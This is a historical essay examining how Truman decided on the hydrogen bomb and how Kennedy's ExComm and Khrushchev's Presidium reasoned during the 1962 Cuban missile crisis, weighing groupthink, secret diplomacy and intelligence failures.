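On 31 January Truman (1950) instructed Lilienthal to determine whether the weapon was feasible and to release no further official information about it. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public only that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. Bethe led twelve physicists in a public appeal for a promise never to use the weapon first, and his *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) appeared in the *Bulletin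 of the Atomic Scientists* in April. By then the government had already decided to pursue the weapon, and the physicists were arguing about how to use it. When a reporter at a news conference asked Truman whether he agreed with McMahon that the country needed a debate, Truman told the reporter to read a statement by Acheson.

### The argument that decided it

The case that persuaded Truman can be set out in four lines:

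1. The Soviet Union can build a hydrogen bomb.
2. It will do so whether or not the United States holds back.
3. It would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have one.
4. Therefore the United States must try to build one too.

AI companies have since made similar arguments about their competitors. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked only whether the Soviets could build the weapon, and almost nobody disputed that they could. Even the commissioners who voted against the Super accepted that the Soviets could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans.

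The claim that the Soviets would go ahead anyway was probably right as well. Yakov Zeldovich's group had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1946, according to *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020). In June 1948 the government assigned a second group, including the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, to help. The impetus was intelligence from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that Soviet leaders took his detailed information as proof of an intensive American effort. In fact, the American work had never had a very high priority.

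The weakest part of the argument for the hydrogen bomb, or Super, was the claim that a Soviet monopoly on it would be intolerable. Truman made his decision without settling whether this was true. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asserted it without explaining what the Soviets could do with a Super that American atomic bombs would not deter. The General Advisory Committee had already said that those bombs would be enough for reprisals. The Atomic Energy Commission had also told Truman that by 1956, building Supers might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than building more atomic bombs would. The commission's staff asked the military what the weapon was for, and the military was slow to answer.

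### Could restraint have worked?

York tried to estimate what it would have cost to follow the advisers' recommendation if the Soviets had carried on regardless. He started from the actual sequence of large tests:

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb design, using liquid deuterium |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
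| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" (American name) | A few hundred kilotons | Partly fusion, with limited yield |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry after adaptation |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | True hydrogen bomb |

Strauss believed that Truman had acted "in the very nick of time", because the Soviets tested a device involving fusion only nine months after Mike. York replies that this device was probably less powerful than King, which used no fusion. The Soviets first tested a device comparable to Mike three years after the American test.

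In York's worst plausible case, the United States starts a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953, and the Soviets still test a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. He thinks that better computers and the results of booster tests would have let the Americans test their own between September 1955 and April 1956, at most about five months behind the Soviets. Such a short lead would have mattered little, because it usually takes several years to go from a successful test to a large number of weapons. York thinks the Soviets would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958, because there would have been no Mike test to show them that a better design existed.

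York's estimate depends on when American scientists would have found the design that worked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found it in 1951. Bethe judged in 1952 that the discovery was largely accidental, while Teller called it a relatively slight modification of ideas known in 1946. If Bethe was right, the Americans might have fallen years behind after a late start. So although Bethe had opposed a crash programme, his view of the discovery makes York's estimate less reassuring. York also argued that the American stock of atomic bombs would have protected the country in the meantime, and that argument does not depend on when the design was found.

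Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks Truman could not have acted on it. A president who renounced the weapon and then saw the Soviets apparently overtake the United States would have suffered enormous political damage. Bundy therefore thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he considered, but that those options were too narrow. The government could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, an idea close to the Fermi–Rabi pledge. Both countries could have continued theoretical research, and each could have watched for the other's tests without sending inspectors.

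Bundy writes that nobody presented Truman with the choice of a test ban, which is a little too strong. The commission's memorandum reported in one sentence that two advisers, Fermi and Rabi, wanted the United States to renounce the bomb only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same, and the advisers' full report was attached. The memorandum also noted that the United States could probably detect the first Soviet test, and it included the proposal by Strauss and Dean to approach Moscow. Truman therefore had the elements of a test ban, but nobody combined them into a plan or argued for it. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea.

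Bundy blames this failure on polarisation. Groupthink does not explain it, because the participants were openly hostile to one another. Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that exploring the Super was unavoidable, then signed the majority annex nine days later, perhaps partly out of disgust at the other side's lobbying. Lilienthal considered Strauss a dirty fighter and did not look for common ground. The two sides then argued over whether to build the weapon, and the conditional option lost its natural supporters.

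Gorelik quotes Sakharov, who wrote in 1989 that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would never have given up the hydrogen bomb. Sakharov believed they would have seen any American halt as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and pressed on in either case. He was a junior physicist in 1949 and did not witness Stalin's decisions, but he came to know the Soviet weapons programme from the inside and had become a prominent critic of the arms race. His judgement counts heavily against the majority's hope that the Soviets would follow an American example.

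This objection counts for less against a test ban, which would not have required either side to trust the other's good intentions. If the Soviets had tested, the Americans would probably have found out and could have resumed their own programme with their research intact. Negotiators would still have had to distinguish a forbidden hydrogen bomb from the booster, which the advisers wanted to test in 1951, and Stalin might well have refused to discuss a ban. York puts the chance that delay would have led to a successful agreement well below even, and his hope rests on Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev being in power by then. But a proposal in early 1950 would hardly have set back the American programme, since its first hydrogen bomb test, Mike, was nearly three years away and research could have continued while the Americans waited for an answer. Vannevar Bush saw that the first test would end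 this chance, and in early 1952 he took the case as far as Acheson, who thought the programme by then had too much momentum to stop.

### Would another president have refused?

Another president would almost certainly have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* concludes that he had little doubt about what he would have to decide. Acheson began with misgivings but reached the same conclusion on much the same evidence. The Republicans were attacking the administration for "losing" China to the communists, and a Republican president would have had even less reason to renounce the weapon. Four days before the meeting, Fuchs confessed to spying. Bundy thinks this came too late to influence Truman, but it would have made it much harder for any president to refuse.

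A shared political culture is only part of the explanation. Conant distrusted the Soviet Union as much as most officials did and wanted conscription and larger conventional forces to oppose it, yet he rejected the Super. Unlike Conant and the other advisers, any president would have had to answer to Congress and the voters if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb first.

How the decision was made depended more on Truman himself. Admiral Robert Dennison, his naval aide, had suggested that people of the calibre of Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant work with the committee of three. A president who insisted on that and wanted to understand the technical choices himself might have discovered that the Fermi–Rabi pledge was compatible with continued research. He would probably still have ordered the research, but he might also have asked Moscow for a test ban.

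## Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In October 1962 Kennedy and his advisers, who became the ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council), argued for nearly two weeks about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Truman had settled the question of the hydrogen bomb in a seven-minute meeting. No verbatim record of that meeting survives, but Kennedy secretly taped many of his. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that none of the advisers knew about the recordings, except possibly the president's brother Robert.

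The tapes leave out whatever people said away from the microphones, but they are more reliable than the memoirs. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel and speechwriter, remembered the night of 27 October as "rancorous". *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) is an edited transcript of that day's meetings. McGeorge Bundy, who had attended them as national security adviser, listened to the tapes repeatedly and heard no one raise their voice in anger.

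### From an air strike to a blockade

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Bundy took the pictures to the White House early on the 16th. The historian Sheldon Stern, who has studied the tapes, writes for History News Network that Kennedy was visibly angry and named the people he wanted at a meeting later that morning. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) lists that day's speakers, who included Robert Kennedy, Vice President Lyndon Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

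Most of Kennedy's advisers began by assuming that the United States would bomb the missiles. McNamara asked the group to agree that any strike must come before the missiles were ready to fire. Kennedy said they were certainly going to take out the missiles, and the open question was how much else to attack. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Joint Chiefs wanted a wider attack and preferred doing nothing to bombing only the missiles. The next day, CIA director John McCone proposed a 24-hour ultimatum followed by a massive strike, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*.

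Two diplomats wanted to talk to the Soviets first. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, saw Kennedy privately on 16 October and followed up with a memorandum suggesting that the two sides negotiate a missile swap. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* quotes his motto for the crisis: "Blackmail and intimidation never; negotiation and sanity always." Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy on 18 October that a private approach was far safer and that, if it failed, the government could still turn to other measures.

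By the evening of 18 October most of the group favoured a blockade, in which the navy would stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba while the government pressed for the missiles' removal. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, whom Kennedy had called in, still argued for an air strike. Bundy opposed any military action because he expected the Soviets to retaliate against West Berlin, which was surrounded by communist East Germany. By the next morning the blockade no longer had a majority. Bundy, who had lain awake that night, told Kennedy that he now favoured a surprise air strike.

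Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs for 45 minutes on 19 October, before leaving on a campaign trip. He described his dilemma before hearing their views, according to the transcript in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001). He expected that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviets would seize West Berlin and his only reply would be to fire nuclear weapons, "which is a hell of an alternative". General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, thought the Soviets would do nothing if the United States stood firm. He said a blockade would lead straight to war and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

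The chiefs agreed on a massive air strike without warning, though Taylor resisted an invasion. Their expertise was less useful than it seemed. LeMay warned that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their mobile missiles in the woods, but American officials realised a few days later that the missiles were far too large to hide there. Taylor admitted that they could never be certain a strike would destroy every missile. The chiefs also had no special knowledge of how Khrushchev would respond, the question that worried Kennedy most. Kennedy told them that the Soviets couldn't let the Americans "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything".

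While Kennedy was away, his advisers argued all day at the State Department. Bundy, Acheson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor wanted the air strike. McNamara still wanted the blockade, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, was wavering. The president had privately asked Bundy to keep the air strike open as an option until he came back, so the advocates of each plan had reason to believe they could still win. Robert Kennedy said that he too had spoken to the president, and that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was "not in our traditions". At Rusk's suggestion, the advisers divided into working groups to develop the two plans in detail.

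The National Security Council (1962) minutes for the following afternoon list about 20 people, including Stevenson but only one of the Joint Chiefs, Taylor. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine".

### The three meetings of 27 October

On Friday 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent Kennedy a long private letter vaguely suggesting that the Soviet Union could withdraw its forces if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A Soviet official in Washington gave an American journalist a clearer version of the same offer. At 9 a.m. the next day Radio Moscow began to broadcast a further demand, that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Council on Foreign Relations' *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* (2026) recounts that McCone opened the ExComm's 10 a.m. meeting by reporting that five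 of the missile sites in Cuba were now operational.

The 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey had been there for only about a year and were already obsolete. Rusk remembered hearing that a tourist with a small rifle could knock holes in them from the public road. But NATO had approved them, and Turkey owned them, though the Americans kept the warheads. The Turks regarded the missiles as proof that they could strike back at the Soviet Union.

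Kennedy saw at once that the offer would seem a very fair trade to "any man at the United Nations or any other rational man". He asked what the Turks had said about removing the missiles and learned that nobody had consulted them, because his advisers feared that even raising the subject would alarm NATO. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, reported that the Turks considered the idea "absolutely anathema". Bundy said the allies would think the United States was selling them out, a view he called irrational but "a terribly powerful fact". Even Stevenson, who had suggested a swap 11 days earlier, now advised against taking up the Turkish demand.

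Early in the afternoon McNamara called Kennedy about a U-2 that had been collecting air samples near the North Pole. It had strayed more than 300 miles into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters had taken off to intercept it. "There is always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. The American fighters sent to escort the U-2 home carried nuclear missiles as their only weapons. The U-2 pilot landed safely in Alaska.

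At the afternoon meeting Kennedy kept returning to the trade. He said they might soon have to bomb Cuba and perhaps invade it "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey", and that the allies would then wish they had accepted the trade. He was convinced that Khrushchev could not retreat from a public demand. Llewellyn Thompson, another former ambassador to Moscow and the member who knew the Soviet leaders best, told him, "I don't agree, Mr. President." Thompson thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Bundy, Sorensen and Robert Kennedy also wanted to answer Friday's letter and leave Turkey out. The president doubted this would work but agreed to try it, and insisted that the reply demand a halt to work on the missile sites.

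Then the group heard that an anti-aircraft missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. McNamara wanted to destroy the launch site at dawn. Kennedy seemed to agree at first, and suggested that they "just take the reprisal without making any announcement". By the evening he had decided to wait, saying they should "keep tomorrow clean". If the gunners in Cuba fired again on Sunday and no satisfactory answer came from Moscow, he expected to attack all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday. Kennedy had only postponed the decision to retaliate, though he is often praised for refusing to, and the attack he had in mind for Monday was much larger than the one McNamara had proposed.

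The argument changed while Kennedy was out of the room for part of the early evening. McNamara said an attack on Cuba would almost certainly lead to an invasion. The Soviets would probably strike the Jupiters, and NATO would have to hit back, at least against Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea. He called this "damned dangerous" and proposed disarming the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba. Johnson asked why the United States did not trade the Jupiters if it was willing to give them up. Ball, who had resisted even discussing them with the Turks, now wanted to accept Khrushchev's offer and protect Turkey with submarines. When Bundy asked what would be left of NATO, Ball replied that if the alliance was no better than that, "it isn't that good to us". McCone also wanted to trade immediately, and to threaten bombing if the Soviets fired on another plane.

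Kennedy missed this discussion. When he came back, Ball and McNamara were apparently out of the room drafting messages. Bundy asked Thompson to explain the disagreement, and Thompson argued against any mention of Turkey. Johnson was there but did not repeat his argument for a trade. Kennedy therefore had more support for the idea than he knew.

| Adviser | 16–20 October | 27 October |
|---|---|---|
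| John F. Kennedy | Air strike on the first day, then the blockade | Preferred trading the Jupiters to attacking Cuba |
| Robert McNamara | Blockade | Disarm the Jupiters before any attack; destroy the site that fired on the U-2 |
| McGeorge Bundy | No military action on the 18th; air strike on the 19th | Against a trade |
| Robert Kennedy | Against a surprise attack | Answer Friday's letter and leave Turkey out |
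| Maxwell Taylor | Air strike, but not an invasion | Reported the chiefs' call for a strike and invasion; would not commit to invading |
| John McCone | Ultimatum, then an air strike | Trade at once, with a threat |
| George Ball | Wavering on the 19th | Against a trade in the morning, for it by the evening |
| Adlai Stevenson | Negotiate a swap | Set the Turkish demand aside |

### The secret assurance about Turkey

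Kennedy adjourned the meeting until nine o'clock and took a few members into the Oval Office. They agreed that Robert Kennedy should give the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a private assurance about the Jupiters. Bundy and Blight name Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Sorensen and Thompson as the other members who probably knew of this mission. Bundy later added Ball and McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, and credited Rusk with the idea.

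*Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (Robert Kennedy, 1962) records that Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, at about 7:15 p.m. and saw him half an hour later. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that the American military was demanding permission to "respond to fire with fire". Robert Kennedy offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and said that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided the Soviets never presented this as part of a bargain. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962), he confirmed the "understanding" on Turkey on 30 October, but the president refused to put it in writing.

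The rest of the ExComm met again at nine without knowing any of this. They discussed what to tell NATO about a possible trade. Robert Kennedy, just back from seeing Dobrynin, urged them not to mention Turkey at the next morning's briefing. Nobody told Taylor or Nitze about his meeting with Dobrynin. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, finds that only about half of President Kennedy's top advisers knew of the deal, and that Johnson did not.

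Even fewer people knew about Kennedy's fallback plan. Rusk revealed in a 1987 letter that the president had told him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier of Columbia University. On a signal from Washington, Cordier was to pass it to U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, who would propose the trade as his own idea. Kennedy could then have accepted a request from the United Nations instead of a Soviet demand. Rusk's letter is the main evidence for the plan. Kennedy never needed the plan, because on Sunday morning Moscow announced that it would withdraw the missiles.

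Kennedy began to hide the deal over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey within hours. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* describes his recorded calls to three former presidents, including one in which he told Truman that he had rejected the demand about Turkey. Former officials admitted only to an informal assurance until January 1989, when Sorensen conceded at a conference in Moscow that the Jupiters had been part of a deal, according to the National Security Archive. A Pentagon study of the crisis drew the wrong conclusions because nobody had told the people writing it about the exchange, according to the Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022).

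Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published after his death, helped to keep the secret. In it he claimed to have suggested ignoring Khrushchev's second letter and answering the first. This became famous as the "Trollope ploy", after the Victorian novelist Anthony Trollope, whose heroines are eager to treat an ambiguous gesture as a marriage proposal. On the tapes, Bundy raises the idea early on the 27th, before Robert Kennedy does, and Thompson persuades the president. The memoir also gives the impression that the U-2 was lost before this decision, but news of the loss arrived afterwards. History News Network reports that Sorensen, who edited the book, left Kennedy's claim to the idea unchallenged.

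Stern argues in History News Network that the ploy is a myth, invented to conceal the agreement on Turkey. The story did serve that purpose. But Kennedy did send a letter that took up Khrushchev's first offer and left out the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, so the ploy was real, though it was only the public half of his offer. Other documents have shown further faults in the memoir. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War records, criticises it for ignoring Havana altogether.

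### What the group did not know

The group's most dangerous gap in knowledge was about the Soviet army in Cuba. The journalist Michael Dobbs, quoted in The Moscow Times' *US Displays Secret Records From Cuban Missile Crisis*, says Kennedy did not know that 42,000 Soviet troops were on the island, ready to resist an invasion. American intelligence had estimated a fraction of that number. The troops also had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons, most of them warheads for cruise missiles. On 19 October Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, told Kennedy about cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo and described them as mainly for coast defence. Nobody at the meeting asked whether any cruise missiles in Cuba could carry nuclear warheads.

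On 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended a large air strike by Monday, followed by an invasion. The invading troops would have faced an army with nuclear weapons that neither they nor the president knew about. Kennedy held back for other reasons, chiefly concern about Berlin and about how world opinion would judge a war over obsolete missiles.

Warheads for the longer-range missiles had been in Cuba since early October, but the CIA never established whether they had arrived. Ray Cline, one of its senior officials, recalled that this was Kennedy's first question at every daily briefing. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the U-2 without Moscow's approval, but several advisers took it as a deliberate escalation, and one State Department official argued that a Soviet crew would not have fired by accident.

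Kennedy and his advisers were also badly informed about their own forces. Kennedy learned only on 27 October, with a Soviet ship approaching, that nobody had told Moscow exactly where the quarantine line was. McNamara did not learn until 1987 that the general in charge of the nuclear bombers had sent the order for a heightened alert uncoded. The air force test-launched a long-range missile from California during the crisis. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), Robert Kennedy recalled that the president worried most when McNamara told him about the use of depth charges against Soviet submarines. Neither the president nor McNamara knew that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

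### Did the ExComm avoid groupthink?

Janis considered the ExComm a model of good procedure, and much of the record supports him. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, the working groups developed rival plans, and Thompson supplied knowledge of Soviet leaders that the group otherwise lacked. Welch and Blight conclude that the transcript of 27 October confirms Janis's view. But Kennedy broke one of Janis's rules that day by stating his own preference within minutes and repeating it for hours. His advisers still contradicted him. They were evidently not afraid to disagree, which seems to have mattered more than whether the leader kept quiet.

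There is evidence on the other side too. Johnson spoke freely only when the president was out. Interviews suggest that Dillon, Nitze and Taylor either did not tell Kennedy everything they thought or later misremembered their views. Welch and Blight point out that good discussion in the Cabinet Room may have had little effect by 27 October, since Kennedy made the crucial decisions elsewhere with a few people. Thompson's argument in the ExComm still changed what Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev. But the ExComm's members could not criticise the secret assurance or the Cordier plan, because they did not know about them.

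The psychologist Clark McCauley divides the group's work into a hasty first decision and a careful second one. The tapes fit this well if the first decision was that the missiles had to go and the second was how to remove them. The group assumed almost immediately that the missiles had to go, although Kennedy, McNamara and Bundy all thought that they did not realistically increase the military threat. On 16 October Kennedy explained that he had publicly promised a month earlier not to allow such missiles in Cuba, and that doing nothing would invite further challenges. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he remarked. These may have been good reasons to act, but the group examined them less carefully than it later examined the choice between a blockade and an air strike.

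Bernstein is harsher. He finds the discussions intellectually poor and often aimless, and he faults the group for

- never asking systematically why Khrushchev had sent the missiles;
- dismissing secret diplomacy before a public confrontation;
- giving little thought to accidents and disobeyed orders;
- ignoring what they owed to people in other countries whom a nuclear war would kill.

His point about diplomacy is strong. Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 18 October and did not reveal that he knew about the missiles. A private warning would have given the Soviets time to finish the sites and to present their own account first. But if Kennedy was right that the missiles changed little militarily, a chance to settle the matter without a public confrontation was worth a few days' delay, and he could still have imposed the blockade afterwards.

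In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the independent historian Lubna Qureshi (2026) disagrees with Janis and argues that false premises guided the group. Kennedy's advisers assumed that the missiles were part of a plan against West Berlin, but in her view Khrushchev was responding to the Jupiters in Turkey and to covert American attacks on Cuba. She adds that the White House smeared Stevenson as an appeaser to punish him for dissenting.

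The tapes support her account of what the group believed. Kennedy told the chiefs there was no doubt that Berlin was what mattered to the Soviets. It is less clear that he was wrong. Bernstein agrees that the group neglected other motives, but thinks Berlin may have been one of the Soviets' motives. A shared mistake is also not the same as groupthink. Kennedy based his belief on his own conversations with Soviet officials, and there is little sign that group pressure produced it. The belief also made him more cautious, because the threat to Berlin was his main argument against bombing Cuba.

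Letters published by the National Security Archive (2022) indicate that Kennedy was behind a hostile article about Adlai Stevenson that the *Saturday Evening Post* published after the crisis. The article came too late to have silenced anyone in October, but it showed future advisers what might happen to them if they dissented. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) calls Stevenson the president's most consequential adviser. His early memorandum did point towards the eventual settlement, but on 27 October he was advising Kennedy not to take up the missile trade.

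### Would another president have chosen differently?

Almost any American president would have insisted that the missiles leave Cuba. Robert Kennedy told his brother during the crisis that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. That may have been an exaggeration, but hardly anyone in the government argued that the country should live with the missiles.

The blockade depended much more on who was president. The Joint Chiefs, the CIA director, the treasury secretary, Bundy and Acheson would all have supported a president who preferred to bomb on 19 October. On 27 October, at least that morning, most of the ExComm would have backed a president who wanted to reject any trade. Johnson's remarks suggest that he would have given up the Jupiters, but he made them when the decision was not his. Nixon had been calling for tougher action against Cuba that autumn.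 At least one of Kennedy's plausible replacements would quite likely have ordered an air strike in the first week.

Welch and Blight go further and put the odds that the Americans would have gone to war at "next to zero", because Kennedy was prepared to trade. This seems too confident. That night he approved calling up 24 air reserve squadrons, whose transport planes an invasion would need, and he was still considering a Monday attack on the anti-aircraft sites, which were manned by Soviet crews. Bernstein's earlier study in *Cuban Missile Crisis* found that the documents do not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out, and the Cordier plan shows only that Kennedy had one more offer ready.

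Kennedy also helped cause the crisis. His administration followed the Bay of Pigs invasion with Operation Mongoose, a secret sabotage campaign against Cuba. On 16 October, with the missiles already in place, he and his brother wanted more sabotage, apparently without realising that the Soviets or Cubans might mistake it for the start of an invasion. He was partly responsible for the Jupiter missiles as well. Much of this would probably have happened under Nixon too, since the plans for the Bay of Pigs and the Jupiters dated from Eisenhower's presidency.

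Kennedy had an early chance to remove the Jupiters. Rusk raised the matter with the Turkish foreign minister in May 1961, before the missiles were in place. The minister replied that his government had only just persuaded parliament to pay for them, and that withdrawing them would damage morale unless American submarines were there to replace them. The submarines would not be ready until spring 1963, and Kennedy accepted the delay.

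## Khrushchev and the Soviet leadership in the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Sending missiles to Cuba was Nikita Khrushchev's own idea. He put it to the Presidium, the top decision-making body of the Soviet Communist Party, on 21 May 1962, the day after he returned from a visit to Bulgaria. Kennedy taped his meetings, but the main record of the Presidium's meetings is a set of terse notes by Vladimir Malin, a senior party official. According to Malin's notes, published in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), Khrushchev wanted a defence treaty with Fidel Castro and nuclear missiles in Cuba under Soviet command. He planned to send the missiles secretly and announce them afterwards, and he called this "an offensive policy".

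### How the plan was approved

Within three days a handful of General Staff officers had written a plan to send 60 missiles and about 44,000 troops across the Atlantic. The Presidium approved it on 24 May. Ivanov (1962), the general who kept a record of that meeting, wrote in *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum* that the decision was unanimous, subject to Castro's agreement. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the need for two meetings is a sign that Khrushchev met resistance. But the General Staff also needed time to write the plan, and Malin's notes contain no objections.

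At least one member, First Deputy Premier Anastas Mikoyan, objected. He had visited Cuba in 1960 and, according to HistoryNet's review of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, told Khrushchev that the island's sparse palm trees could not hide missile launchers. He warned that the Americans would find the launchers and bomb them, probably killing Soviet soldiers, and asked what Moscow would do then. Khrushchev eventually told him, "Let's not talk about it anymore," and said they would ask Castro and then decide.

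A Soviet delegation left for Cuba at the end of May. It included Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who had commanded the strategic missile forces only since April and travelled disguised as an agricultural expert. *Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) describes him as an artilleryman who knew little about missiles. When he returned, he told Khrushchev that the palm trees would hide the missiles.

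Drawing on party records and on Defence Ministry documents that Russia declassified in May 2022, the historians Radchenko and Zubok recount how warnings failed to get through. In June, when Aleksei Dementyev, a military adviser stationed in Cuba, began to tell Khrushchev that American U-2 planes would see the missiles, Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky kicked him under the table. Malinovsky was acting as what Janis called a mindguard. In July General Igor Statsenko, the commander of the missile division, flew over the sites and found that the palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. General Issa Pliev, the commander of all Soviet forces in Cuba, twice asked Moscow to let him move some of the sites. The General Staff refused both times, rejecting some of the new locations only because they departed from its directive.

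The planners also sent the troops in hurricane season and, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, seem not to have realised what a tropical climate would do to the equipment. Soldiers reported corrosion and generator failures, but Moscow did not act on requests for help until August.

Radchenko and Zubok think the truth about the palm trees never reached Khrushchev. Statsenko's report probably didn't, but if HistoryNet's account is correct, Khrushchev had already heard the same objection from Mikoyan in May. In that case, he had two opinions about the trees and accepted the one that suited his plan.

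This evidence also bears on Graham Allison's theory that organisations follow their routines whoever is in charge. In the later edition of his book, written with the historian Philip Zelikow, he argued that the missile sites were poorly camouflaged because Soviet crews had never needed to hide them. Radchenko and Zubok reply that the officers in Cuba understood the danger and tried to find better sites. They blame a command so centralised that nobody would reopen a question their superiors had settled. Allison's broader point still partly holds, since rejecting a site because it doesn't match the directive is also a kind of routine.

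### Why he wanted missiles in Cuba

Khrushchev told the Presidium in October that he had wanted to restrain the United States from attacking Cuba. He had reason to worry, because he regarded the Bay of Pigs as a trial run and the sabotage under Operation Mongoose was continuing. But a public treaty and a force of Soviet troops might have deterred an invasion without the missiles, and secret missiles could not deter anyone until he announced them.

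The missiles would also have improved the nuclear balance for the Soviet Union, which had few weapons that could reach the United States from Soviet territory but many shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis* treats the two aims as connected, since a balance of fear would keep Cuba safe. Radchenko and Zubok add resentment as a motive. The Americans had missiles in Turkey and Italy, and Khrushchev thought they should put up with Soviet missiles nearby as he had put up with theirs. He also feared that if Cuba fell, China would use the defeat to challenge his leadership of the communist world.

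Berlin is unlikely to have been Khrushchev's main reason for sending missiles to Cuba, although Kennedy's advisers suspected that West Berlin was the real target. He may have hoped in the summer to gain something there. Notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive show that on 1 July the Presidium discussed negotiations with Castro's brother Raúl and then a proposal to halve the Western garrison in Berlin, but that doesn't mean Khrushchev planned to trade one for the other. In late October, when he set his terms for removing the missiles, he asked for nothing in Berlin.

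Khrushchev's colleagues shared most of these aims, so the aims alone cannot explain the choice of secret missiles. His temperament helps explain it. He gave the military three days to plan an operation unlike any it had attempted, assured Raúl Castro that Kennedy would do nothing, and seems to have had no plan in case the Americans found the missiles early. Radchenko and Zubok call the deployment a gamble that depended on "improbably good luck".

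Khrushchev's outbursts are poor evidence of what he would do. On 24 October, in a letter published as *Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy*, he accused the United States of "outright piracy". By then the Presidium had ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back.

### The night of 22–23 October

The Presidium met at ten in the evening, Moscow time, on 22 October. Its members knew that Kennedy was about to speak on Cuba but not what he would say. Malinovsky guessed that the speech was an election stunt and did not expect a sudden attack. Khrushchev was more worried. According to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he said that the Soviet forces would respond if the Americans attacked, and that this could grow into a large-scale war.

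He then considered what those forces should be allowed to do. He first thought they should not use nuclear weapons at the outset, but could use tactical ones, which are short-range battlefield weapons, if American troops landed from the air. They would need orders from Moscow to fire the missiles that could reach American cities. Malinovsky advised the group to hold off until one in the morning, because otherwise the Americans would have grounds to use nuclear weapons themselves. At about that time the text of Kennedy's speech announcing a blockade arrived, and the members adjourned until ten o'clock.

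Pliev never received the authority that Khrushchev had considered giving him. *Warsaw Pact*, a study of Soviet nuclear command, describes an earlier draft order, dated 8 September, that would have let Pliev use tactical missiles against an invasion if he had lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defence. Malinovsky never signed it. On 22 and 25 October he sent cables forbidding any nuclear use without Moscow's explicit permission. His *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962) repeated the ban on 27 October and listed the weapons it covered. The list omitted the nuclear torpedoes on four submarines that the Presidium had told to keep going.

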